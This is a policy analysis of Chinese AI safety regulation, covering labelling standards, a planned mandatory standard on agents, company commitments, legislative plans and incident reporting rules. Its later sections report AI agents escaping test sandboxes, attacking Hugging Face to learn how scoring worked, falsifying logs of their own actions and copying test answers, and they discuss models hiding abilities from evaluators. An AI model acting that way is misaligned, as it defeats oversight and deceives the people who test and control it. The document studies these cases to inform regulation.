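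This hardly weakens the duty, because a company that skips labels can face problems at several points. The earlier departmental rules still apply, and the mandatory standard forbids supplying a service that does not meet it. Article 12 requires a provider to submit material on its labelling when it files an algorithm or undergoes a security assessment. Article 7 requires app stores to check the same material before they list an app.

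The requirements also changed as the guidance became mandatory. The 2023 guide called for visible text covering at least 0.3% of the screen or at least 20 pixels high, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023). The mandatory standard requires the text on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side, or 50 pixels if that side is 1,000 pixels long. For audio, it allows either a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard also applies to platforms that spread content, whereas the guide was for providers of generative AI.

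The watermarking provision became weaker in the mandatory standard. The guide called for a hidden watermark in images, video and audio, and specified that any five-second stretch of a video should contain the whole mark. In the mandatory standard, as Geopolitechs translates it, a watermark inside the content is optional, and providers only have to put information in the file's metadata. Metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The drafters seem to have required only what every company could do and any inspector could check.

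Guidance continued after the duty took effect. Li Qiangzhi, of the government think tank CAICT, wrote in 2025 that seven practice guides accompanied the mandatory standard. According to Geopolitechs, regulators published detailed instructions with the measures because companies were frustrated by vague rules. So companies can want guidance to become more specific if they are already under a duty and want to know how to meet it.

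TC260's labelling guide explained how to carry out an existing obligation, whereas its safety frameworks mostly describe dangers, including loss of control, that no binding rule requires developers to prevent. A standard on evasion would have to set out how to prevent it, and the law would also have to require developers to do so.

### The standard on agents

A mandatory standard can provide both, and China has begun work on one for agents. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委 (2026)) ordered work on "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求). The project is first on a list of 29 mandatory standards, most of which cover products such as woodworking machines, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The CAC, listed under its party name, is responsible for the project, and TC260 will organise the work. The lead drafters are China Mobile,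 an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

The drafters have 18 months, so the standard is due at the end of December 2027. If companies then get six months to prepare, as they did for labels, it would take effect in mid-2028, nearly four years after the first safety framework.

A telecoms newspaper report republished by Xinhua gives some idea of the standard's contents. It says the risk has spread from what AI outputs to what agents do on their own, and lists information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departure from what was intended (意图偏离). The standard is supposed to turn the official red lines on safety into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access.

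Malfunction usually concerns an agent's permissions and tools. If the final text requires an agent to stay within its permissions and stop when told, control will become a legal duty for many more products than the phones MIIT licenses. Departure from intent might also cover evasion, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, but it would include ordinary errors too, such as booking a flight to the wrong city. Drafters who followed the labelling precedent would focus on ordinary errors because they are easier to test.

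The standard also covers only agents offered to the public, so it would repeat the main limit of the generative AI measures.

### What else is being written

TC260 has been preparing to do more work on AI safety standards. AI Safety in China reports that the committee set up a working group for AI safety, which could speed up national standards. The group's second full meeting of 2026, in May, drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's plan for the year included agent safety among its six priorities for AI safety standards. The committee's 90-page report on agents proposed eight more standards, and AI Safety in China expects a general framework standard to come first.

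| Document | Status | Bearing on control |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response guide for generative AI | Issued September 2025, voluntary | Preparing for, detecting, handling and recovering from incidents |
| Standard on agents' data security | Proposed by April 2026 | How agents process data |
| Seven standards on connecting agents | Issued by June 2026 | Identity, discovery, collaboration and use of tools |
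| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Ordered June 2026, mandatory once issued | Permissions, tools and departures from intent |
| Guidelines on deploying and using agents | Issued 1 July 2026, voluntary | Security at organisations that run agents |
| State-led safety benchmark for large models | Under construction in July 2026 | Data leaks and made-up answers, among other concerns |
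| Standard on grading AI applications | Draft, July 2026 | Which applications need stronger safeguards |
| Practice guide on interaction between agents | Consultation closed 12 August 2026 | Security when agents deal with each other |
| Eight standards proposed in TC260's agent report | Six planned within one to two years | Includes security testing and evaluation of agents |

Most of this work concerns how agents connect, handle data and fit into an organisation. The July guidelines are for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *security guidelines for deployment and use of intelligent agents*. These organisations usually cannot see how the model was trained. The seven connection standards, described in Levi Li's *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (2026), will help agents work together at least as much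 as they help people control them. The data security proposal, described in SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), would move from static rules for traditional systems to continuous oversight of the data an agent handles.

Even so, the process is quick. TC260 gave the public two weeks to comment on its guide to interaction between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*. When officials want a technical text on agents, they can evidently get one within months.

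Tests of frontier (the most capable) models are further behind. TC260's emergency guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted when the guide came out. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have started building a benchmark for large models and that their concerns include data leaks and made-up answers. CAICT has gone further by adding frontier risks to its own safety benchmark. CAICT's benchmark is the most promising source for a future standard on evasion, because drafters need a test before they can set a pass mark. But companies do not have to take CAICT's test to launch a model.

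### A yardstick for regulators

A framework might also influence companies directly, without any standard in between. AI law scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview for 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but is a yardstick (标尺) regulators can use to assess companies. Wen said companies should therefore meet it themselves first, which would also earn users' trust. The English version in China Daily is milder, calling the framework a "benchmark" that regulators "may follow".

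This is a scholar's view of what regulators can do, and neither version gives an example of a regulator doing so. It is still plausible, because the CAC has no published criteria for accepting a filing. An official could point to the clause in the framework, ask a developer how it would notice a model concealing its abilities, and wait for a satisfactory answer, and few companies with a filing pending would object that the framework is voluntary.

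The guidance would work better as a standard for some hazards than for others. An official can compare an agent's permissions with what its task requires. The clause on models that deceive their evaluators does not define an acceptable test result, so an official could establish that a company had tested for deception but not whether the result was good enough.

Ideas from the frameworks also appear in other voluntary texts. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Fourteen months later, twenty organisations promised an automatic cut-off in the industry pact on agents, and Science and Technology Daily describes that cut-off as a circuit breaker (熔断) too. The idea is common enough that the organisations may have taken it from elsewhere. None of them was required to adopt it.

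### What companies have promised

Chinese companies began making collective promises about AI safety soon after the first framework. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories promised to assess models and services before release and to keep testing them throughout their life. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment checks, which assess whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also promised to manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

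Alignment checks are the part of the promise most relevant to evasion, and continuous testing could catch a problem in the laboratory. But a company can keep that promise by running almost any test. The passages Zhang and colleagues quote set no threshold at which a company must stop, and do not require it to show anyone the results.

An updated version followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and five more companies joined. Under it, signatories should examine the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" more closely, which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That would be progress on AI-assisted weapons, but the new wording concerns what people do with a model and adds little about models that act against their developers.

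The same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a much more specific document. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a model for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on releasing the model or developing it further.

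Under the framework, developers should predict a model's abilities from its planned size and resources before training, test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. For biological risks, the framework specifies which benchmarks to use. Its lines are capability-based triggers, which the CAC's rules lack. But the framework binds only developers who choose to adopt it, and they judge for themselves whether they have crossed a line.

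### What companies have published

Promises to test are easier to find than published results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capability, both relevant to loss of control. It did not publish the evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues, who mention no other company in this context. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models DeepSeek tested, how hard it tried to elicit these behaviours, or what result would have made it hold a model back.

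Outside testers can fill part of the gap. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that evaluates frontier models independently of their developers, and it announces the results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

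The first finding, if it is right, fits companies' incentives. They have commercial and legal reasons to stop users from obtaining dangerous instructions, and they can easily demonstrate a refusal. They get less credit for showing that a model accepts correction. The platform measures how models behave, not what their developers disclose, so a score doesn't reliably show whether a developer has internal thresholds or how strict they are. Concordia also helped write the risk framework, so it has an interest in the kind of testing it recommends.

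Companies appeared to be more active in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the cyber-offence abilities of Moonshot's Kimi, and work by DeepSeek against "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. DeepSeek's work is the most relevant to evasion, since the models in TC260's examples broke out of test environments to raise their scores. Each company made its own decisions and can reverse them.

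California has turned this kind of voluntary policy into law. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make similar policies compulsory. Chinese regulators could work from the Shanghai framework, but little has been published about how companies have applied it.

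### Does loss of control have enough political support?

The reason to expect binding rules is how China has regulated AI so far. Sheehan and Singer predict that China will turn its frameworks into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has with its voluntary guidance. China's labelling rules fit this prediction, and the mandatory standard on agents, which is still in progress, would be a second example.

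At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. A new national emergency plan issued two months earlier listed AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhao Jingwu reported on 4 December 2026 that a new five-year plan for digital policy calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device AI models, and services that simulate human interaction. Filing turned a voluntary standard into a condition for launching chatbots, and it could do the same for agents.

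Sceptics can reply that labelling became compulsory because it served something the state already wanted. A label helps officials trace who made a fake video, and the party cared about controlling information long before generative AI. Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the priority, and they find that China still gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks. They also describe the hope behind this work on standards, that good tests will make burdensome new regulation unnecessary. On that reading, many of the standards are meant to stay voluntary.

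Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy. The rules on AI companions and the order for an agent standard have since made the CAC look less reluctant. The history of TC260's own texts is a stronger reason to doubt that guidance becomes obligatory. Its clause on deception and self-replication disappeared when the document became a national standard, much as the hidden watermark became optional when labelling became mandatory. Guidance seems more likely to harden into requirements when compliance is easy to verify, and evasion by AI systems is unusually difficult to detect.

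The sceptics are probably right that concern about loss of control will not produce binding rules by itself. But this concern overlaps with cybersecurity, which has a powerful regulator, a law with real penalties and its own standards committee. Zhao's main worry about agents that get out of control is that they can scan for weaknesses and guess passwords without tiring, while defenders still depend on people. An agent that breaks into a network is a security problem whether a criminal directed it or it acted on its own, so the state has a reason to act that does not depend on any view about the future of AI.

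Guidance on malfunction therefore has the best chance of becoming a mandatory standard, as labelling did, and guidance on evasion has some chance where evasion looks like hacking. A model that hides its abilities from its developer damages no network, and neither cybersecurity nor content officials have an obvious reason to require testing for this. Mandatory standards on a general loss of human control are even further off, since nobody has proposed a test that a product could fail. The draft agent standard will be the first good evidence of how far the drafters want to go, particularly if it requires a stop mechanism that the agent cannot access.

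## Is China moving towards a law that requires human control of AI?

A mandatory standard can bind companies that sell agents, but a national law is the surest way to set heavy penalties or to cover models not offered to the public. China took a small step towards such a law by amending its Cybersecurity Law. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a new article on AI, Article 20.

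### Article 20: a duty for companies or a task for the state?

Under Article 20, the state is to "improve ethical norms for artificial intelligence, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The state is also to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to use AI to improve cybersecurity.

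The state is the subject of every clause in Article 20, and the article imposes no duties on developers. A developer that never checks whether its model can be switched off therefore does not breach it. The article also has no penalty attached. The amendment rewrote many of the law's penalty clauses, but none of them refers to Article 20.

This was a choice, since the same amendment made other penalties much heavier. The maximum fine for failing to protect a network rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other operators, according to Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress. If an agent wrecked its own company's systems, regulators might be able to use these fines, but only to punish weak network security. A company with good defences would probably not be fined, even if it could not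 control its model.

Legislators added the article after the first reading because some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public wanted the law to respond to AI, both by supporting innovation and by preventing risks. A legislative committee recommended a text on 24 October 2025. Four days later, the Standing Committee adopted a slightly different version, in which the state promotes the "application" of AI as well as its healthy development. In the newspaper article *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which appears in English in Cowhig (2026), the law scholar Zou Xuegeng reads the provision as a balance that leaves AI subject to regulation without treating it simply as a danger to contain.

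Article 20 may still matter for later rules, because a ministry needs a basis in higher law to add to companies' obligations. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global (2025), thinks the article provides a legal foundation for future regulations on AI safety. The CAC could argue that a rule requiring tests for evasion implements the state's task of risk assessment. A company could reply that the legislature gave this task to the state and did not authorise ministries to pass it on to companies.

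The CAC would probably win that argument, but a new rule based on Article 20 alone could normally carry only the small fines that ministries may create themselves, because the article sets no penalty for a departmental rule to elaborate on. For larger fines, the CAC would need another law or a State Council regulation.

### The general AI law, from 2023 to 2026

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft from the list and promised only to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". Officials took up the idea of a comprehensive law again in 2026, but the bill did not return to the list.

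| Date | Source | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | A draft AI Law, in preparation |
| 2025 | State Council plan | Legislation for AI's healthy development, with no named bill |
| March 2026 | Legislature's work report | Stronger "legislative research" |
| April 2026 | Standing Committee plan | A preparatory project with no title |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Faster comprehensive legislation, with no named bill |
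| August 2026 | Foreign ministry official at the UN | Faster research into broader AI legislation |
| November 2026 | NDRC, the planning agency | Faster "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), Zhao Leji, the legislature's chairman, listed 32 laws that the legislature planned to write or revise during the year. He mentioned AI separately and promised research on it.

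The Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) revised its own plan on 20 April, listing 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI is in a third group, preparatory projects. The relevant bodies research and draft these, and the committee schedules a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). AI ranks low even within this group, because the plan names some preparatory bills, such as a telecommunications law, but mentions AI only as a field for which legislation should be prepared, alongside online violence.

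A bill's place in the plan matters. A law against cross-border corruption was among the 19 bills due for a first review in 2026, and legislators adopted it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same meeting, they ratified an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed, but they did not pass an AI law.

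In the preface to its 2026 plan, the State Council also promises to accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI, but the plan lists no AI law. It lists 14 draft laws to submit and 28 more to prepare, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan does include a revision of the measures on internet information services from 2000.

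Officials' wording has also shifted back and forth. In March the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of accelerating research. The May plan left out the word "research", but a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, used it again at a State Council press conference on 27 May, as did Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, at the United Nations in August. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, of the NDRC, left it out and promised both a foundational law and narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. The presence or absence of one word should not be given much weight, but the subject has clearly received more official attention in 2026 than in 2025.

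Nobody outside government can see how far the drafting of the AI law has got. Delegates to the legislature submitted 268 bills in 2025, and its committees reported on them at the end of the year. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter that follows the legislature, Changhao found no meaningful news about the AI law in those reports.

Even a published draft would probably take a while to become law. The Cybersecurity Law had its first reading in June 2015, passed after a third reading in November 2016 and took effect in June 2017. At that pace, an AI law introduced in early 2027 would take effect in early 2029. The legislature can move faster, as it did with the corruption law, but an AI law would affect far more ministries and companies.

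### What could the law contain?

Legal scholars have written complete drafts of what an AI law might look like, but none has official status. Two are well known. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the Model AI Law in August 2023 and has revised it several times. A group of scholars including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a rival text, usually called the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024.

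They differ mainly over licensing. The Model AI Law would create a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Developers and providers would need a permit for anything on the list, but only a filing for anything else. The Scholars' Draft has no such list and instead sets heavier duties, such as risk assessment, for a category called "critical AI".

Both drafts contain special provisions for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The Model AI Law gives their developers additional duties. The Scholars' Draft counts a foundation model as critical AI once its computing power, number of parameters or scale of use reaches a certain level, which the draft does not specify. Even a crude measure such as size is a better trigger for rules on loss of control than a service's power to sway public opinion.

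The Model AI Law has the more useful design for dealing with evasion, because its permit covers development. A regulator could see a listed model before any user did. But officials would still have to write the list, and if they listed uses, such as medical diagnosis or driving, a general-purpose model would fall outside it, much as it falls outside the ethics review item on highly autonomous systems.

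The Model AI Law also includes the principle that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI. The principle alone adds little to what TC260 has already written. To create a duty, the law would have to require a particular company to install a way of stopping the model and prove that it works. Under the Model AI Law, officials could make that proof a condition of the permit. Under the Scholars' Draft, it would fit most naturally in the risk assessment for critical AI, and its force would depend on whether a bad result stopped the company from going ahead.

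Newer proposals deal more with agents. Zhejiang University published a draft of 99 articles on 24 September 2026 and a second version on 7 November. According to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, the second version deals with questions such as who pays when an agent orders the wrong meal, whether giving an agent a task also gives it legal authority to act for the user, and whether the user's consent is enough to let the agent into an app whose owner objects. Courts will need answers to these questions, but all three concern malfunction and commercial disputes, and assume an agent that is trying to do what its user asked.

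The first Zhejiang version also suggests that companies will resist licensing. Scholars interviewed by the Chinese news outlet Caixin said this version responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A permit for training a powerful model would add another procedure, much earlier than the existing ones.

### What have China's leaders said?

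The party's most formal statement came in July 2024, at the Central Committee's third plenum, a meeting that sets policy direction for years. Its decision called for a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause is in a passage on public security, after clauses on food and drug safety and biosecurity. Generative AI comes up separately, in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion. So by 2024 the party leadership was treating AI both as a content problem and as a possible hazard to the public, although the decision did not describe the hazard.

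Xi Jinping was more specific in April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. He said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. Besides asking for monitoring and emergency systems, he called for faster work on laws, regulations and ethical guidelines. But the session's main theme was technological self-reliance, and Xi spent much of his speech on chips, software and applications.

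In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control and asked the authorities to watch both intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reports. These appear to be two of the three categories in TC260's frameworks. If so, China's top leader is using the frameworks' terms, which is some evidence that they reflect more than a technical committee's concerns. At the end of the month, Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the NDRC, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and said that people should lead AI's development.

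The security services have a different emphasis. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. An official's call for much more control over AI may therefore be mainly about foreigners using it to attack China.

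None of these statements creates a duty for companies. A leader's words can still prompt ministries in China to act, but officials can carry out an instruction to keep AI under control in several ways, including by censoring chatbots more strictly.

### How serious is the concern?

People who follow Chinese policy explain these signals in different ways.

Sheehan and Singer give good reasons to think that the 2025 framework was written mainly for readers in China. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week. At the United Nations General Assembly a week later, China instead presented a rather vague plan for international cooperation on AI. The first framework had also led to Chinese standards within months, which a text written for foreigners would not need to do. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one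 of the most important changes in the second version. Sheehan and Singer cautiously conclude that Beijing may be giving real weight to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

The weakness in this argument is that warnings are easy to issue. Almost all the measures that have so far placed a burden on Chinese companies concern content, labels or malfunction. Someone could accept all of Sheehan and Singer's findings and still think that evasion is a low priority.

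One reading is that officials may well be worried but don't want to commit to rules for a technology they do not yet understand. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (2026) that AI legislation is a problem for the whole world and must balance regulating AI with safeguarding its development. The prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily reported an early consensus among scholars that China should not expect to write one comprehensive law in a single step. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, a legislative official, favours a tailored approach. Article 20 fits this reading, since the legislature added an AI clause to an existing law when it had no general AI law.

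Experience supports caution about legislating. If China had passed the AI law it listed in 2023, the drafters would have had chatbots in mind, and much of the text might have needed rewriting once companies started selling agents.

Caution helps explain why China has no general AI law, but it does little to explain why there is no narrow rule on loss of control. Chinese ministries pride themselves on quickly writing small rules for single problems, and the CAC wrote one for AI companions within months. It could do the same for, say, reporting cases in which a model disables its monitoring, without having to settle broader questions about the future of AI. The narrow rule may be missing because officials do not know how to test for evasion, or because industry would object.

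China's statements and actions on human control of AI may be diplomatic messaging. The first framework's stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and every version has had an official English text. Xi spoke about human control at an international conference, and the August statement about a faster AI law came from a diplomat at the UN. In November the legislature ratified an international AI organisation while its own AI bill still had no title. A government that wanted to look responsible abroad and lead a bloc of countries on AI would do all of this whether or not it feared losing control.

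But the same government would have little reason to order a mandatory standard on agents or make phone makers submit upgrades to experts, because hardly anyone abroad was asking for either. Messaging can also have unintended effects. Once Xi has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, an official who wants a stricter rule can quote him.

In September 2026 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Chinese suspicion of such calls has a reasonable basis. American companies lead in frontier AI, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has supported those restrictions. If everyone slowed down at once, the American companies would stay ahead, so Anthropic's warnings about extinction can easily look to Beijing like an argument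 for preserving that lead.

But a warning may be true whatever the motive behind it, and TC260 evidently takes some of these companies' evidence seriously, because its third framework relies on industry reports of models evading control. The official press is also divided. Procuratorate Daily opened its October article on AI legislation with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of growing risk, and treated this as a reason for the whole world to reconsider how it governs AI.

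A Chinese official could consistently fear that agents will get out of control, doubt that a general law would help, enjoy the credit abroad for raising the subject, and refuse to slow down on American terms. Many probably hold several of these views at once. The main disagreement is about how far China would delay models or sacrifice growth to keep AI under control, and public statements are poor evidence on that.

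### What evidence would separate these readings?

The strongest evidence would be a Chinese regulator seriously setting back a leading Chinese developer because its model evaded oversight. For example, the CAC might hold back a model that hid its abilities from testers, even though its answers were politically safe. If officials did this without announcing it in English, it would be very hard to explain as diplomacy. Placing independent monitors inside DeepSeek or Alibaba would be similarly strong evidence, because it would greatly reduce the companies' secrecy and take up much of their time. Anthropic has called for such monitors inside AI companies, and The Straits Times notes that China has proposed nothing of the kind.

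The text of a draft law would also help show which reading is right. A clause saying that people should control AI would fit all the readings, because it would impose no specific duty. A requirement that developers test for evasion before release, whether or not they offer the public a service, would point strongly to real concern. So would a duty to report incidents that happened inside the laboratory and harmed no one, since regulators would not otherwise hear of them. If the draft instead dealt with data, copyright, liability and support for industry, and mentioned control only as a principle in the first chapter, the concern would look either weak or heavily outweighed by other priorities.

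If caution explains the delay, duties to keep AI under human control should appear piecemeal and become stricter as testing methods improve. The planned revisions to the product quality law and the new telecommunications law would be good places for them, as would the mandatory standard on agents. If the tests arrived and the duties still did not follow, caution would no longer explain the delay, which would suggest that protecting industry mattered more.

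If the diplomatic reading is right, the gap between what China promises abroad and what it requires at home should widen. One could check this fairly easily by seeing whether, a year after Chinese diplomats make each commitment on human control, a Chinese rule requires companies to meet it.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese critics object to any slowdown or only to slowing down alone. An offer of equal limits that both sides could verify, and that also covered American companies, would test this. If Beijing refused, competition would be the better explanation for its position. If it accepted, the talk of a Cold War tactic would look like an objection to the terms rather than to slowing down itself.

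The next evidence may be the legislature's plan for 2027, which its leaders may settle within weeks, since they approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025. If the new plan lists an AI law by name among the bills for a first review, officials will have kept the promise they have been making since March to speed up AI legislation, though we would still need to read the bill to know whether they want it to require human control. If the plan again lists AI only as an untitled project to review as circumstances allow, any duty to keep AI under human control will have to come from ministries and standards committees for at least another year.

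## Would existing rules catch a model that evades control before it is released?

Until the legislature passes an AI law, Chinese officials will have to handle an escaped model under existing rules. Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model is supposed to attack only practice targets, but it gets out of the test environment and into another company's server. The testing company's obligations then depend mainly on whether the model caused harm. If it did not, the authorities might never hear about the escape.

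### Two escapes in the summer of 2026

Something very similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company investigating for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that, in a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the automated scoring worked. The models in the test included one that OpenAI had not released.

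The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. A regulator may therefore not be able to learn from a company's logs exactly what its model did. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told China Central Television that Hugging Face could not tell at first who was attacking it. In such a case, the developer is much better placed than the victim to explain what happened.

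In August the American firm Frontier Security reported the other escape, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). K3 copied the answers to the test from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but did not attack anyone.

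The British AI Security Institute took no part in the test, although The Straits Times described the sandbox as the institute's. Frontier had used the institute's free software, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the institute blames the way Frontier configured it. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that Frontier says it kept the default settings. The article's headline uses 失控 (loss of control) for what was essentially cheating in an exam.

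### What the AI rules require

The generative AI measures would not apply to the Hangzhou company, because Article 2 exempts models not offered to the public. The agent rules would not catch its model either. The May Opinions' definition of an agent covers such a model, but the Opinions create no enforceable duty, and MIIT's November notice concerns phones and other devices.

Ethics review does apply, so the project's leader must report the changed risk to the ethics committee, which can stop the work. But the committee usually belongs to the company, and the review measures do not clearly require it to tell a regulator about the escape. It is debatable whether a hacking test is on the list for expert re-review. If it is, the company reports on the project once a year, by 31 March, so the authorities might not learn of an escape in April until eleven months later.

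### Network security and criminal law

The company is also a network operator under the Cybersecurity Law, like almost any business with servers. Regulators could fine it for failing to protect its network, but they could fine the victim on the same ground, since the model got into the victim's server. The law also forbids breaking into other people's networks, but it is less clear how that ban applies when no person decided to break in.

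Articles 285 and 286 of China's Criminal Law punish people who intrude into computer systems or damage them, but both require intent. If nobody at the company told the model to leave the test environment, the escape would probably not be a hacking crime, even if the company had been careless.

The engineers could face prosecution, however, if they watched the model attack a real server and kept the test running to see how far it would get. Under Article 14, intent includes knowing that an act will cause harm and letting the harm happen. Criminal law therefore gives engineers a strong reason to stop a model once they know what it is doing, but not to look for escapes they have missed.

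### When must somebody report the escape?

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, so they cover a laboratory with no public product. The main duties to report were already in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The new rules specify who reports to whom, and how fast. The translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives these deadlines, which start when the operator learns of the incident:

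| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of affected critical infrastructure | The responsible agency and the police | 1 hour | The two highest grades go to national level within half an hour |
| Central government agencies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The two highest grades go to the national CAC within an hour |
| All other operators, including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The national CAC within an hour |

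The first report must state which organisation and systems are involved, when and where the incident happened, what it has affected and how the operator has responded. If the cause is still unclear, the operator has 24 hours to supply the remaining details. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, and report any suspected crime to the police immediately. An operator that took proper precautions and reported as required may receive a lighter penalty or none. If late, missing or false reports lead to serious harm, the operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties.

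These deadlines are short by international standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's law on frontier AI allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and California's allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

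China's thresholds are less demanding. The CAC sorts incidents into four grades, and the lowest needs no report under these rules. In the CAC's December 2023 draft, an incident normally reached the highest grade if it met any one of several conditions, including:

- a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information
- a direct economic loss of at least 100 million yuan (about US$14 million)
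- a complete stoppage of critical infrastructure for six hours, or of its main functions for 24 hours
- disruption to water, power, fuel, heating or transport for more than 10 million people

Reporting starts two grades lower, so much smaller incidents than this can also require a report. But if a model read a few files on one company's server, the incident would probably fall in the lowest grade, below the reporting threshold.

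A harmless escape would not count as an incident. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition, an incident must harm networks, systems or data and have negative effects on the nation, society and economy. The possible causes include software defects, so officials need not decide whether the model had an intention. But a model that leaves its sandbox and only reads a public website has harmed nothing. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), makes the same distinction, classing K3's escape as a hazard and not an incident.

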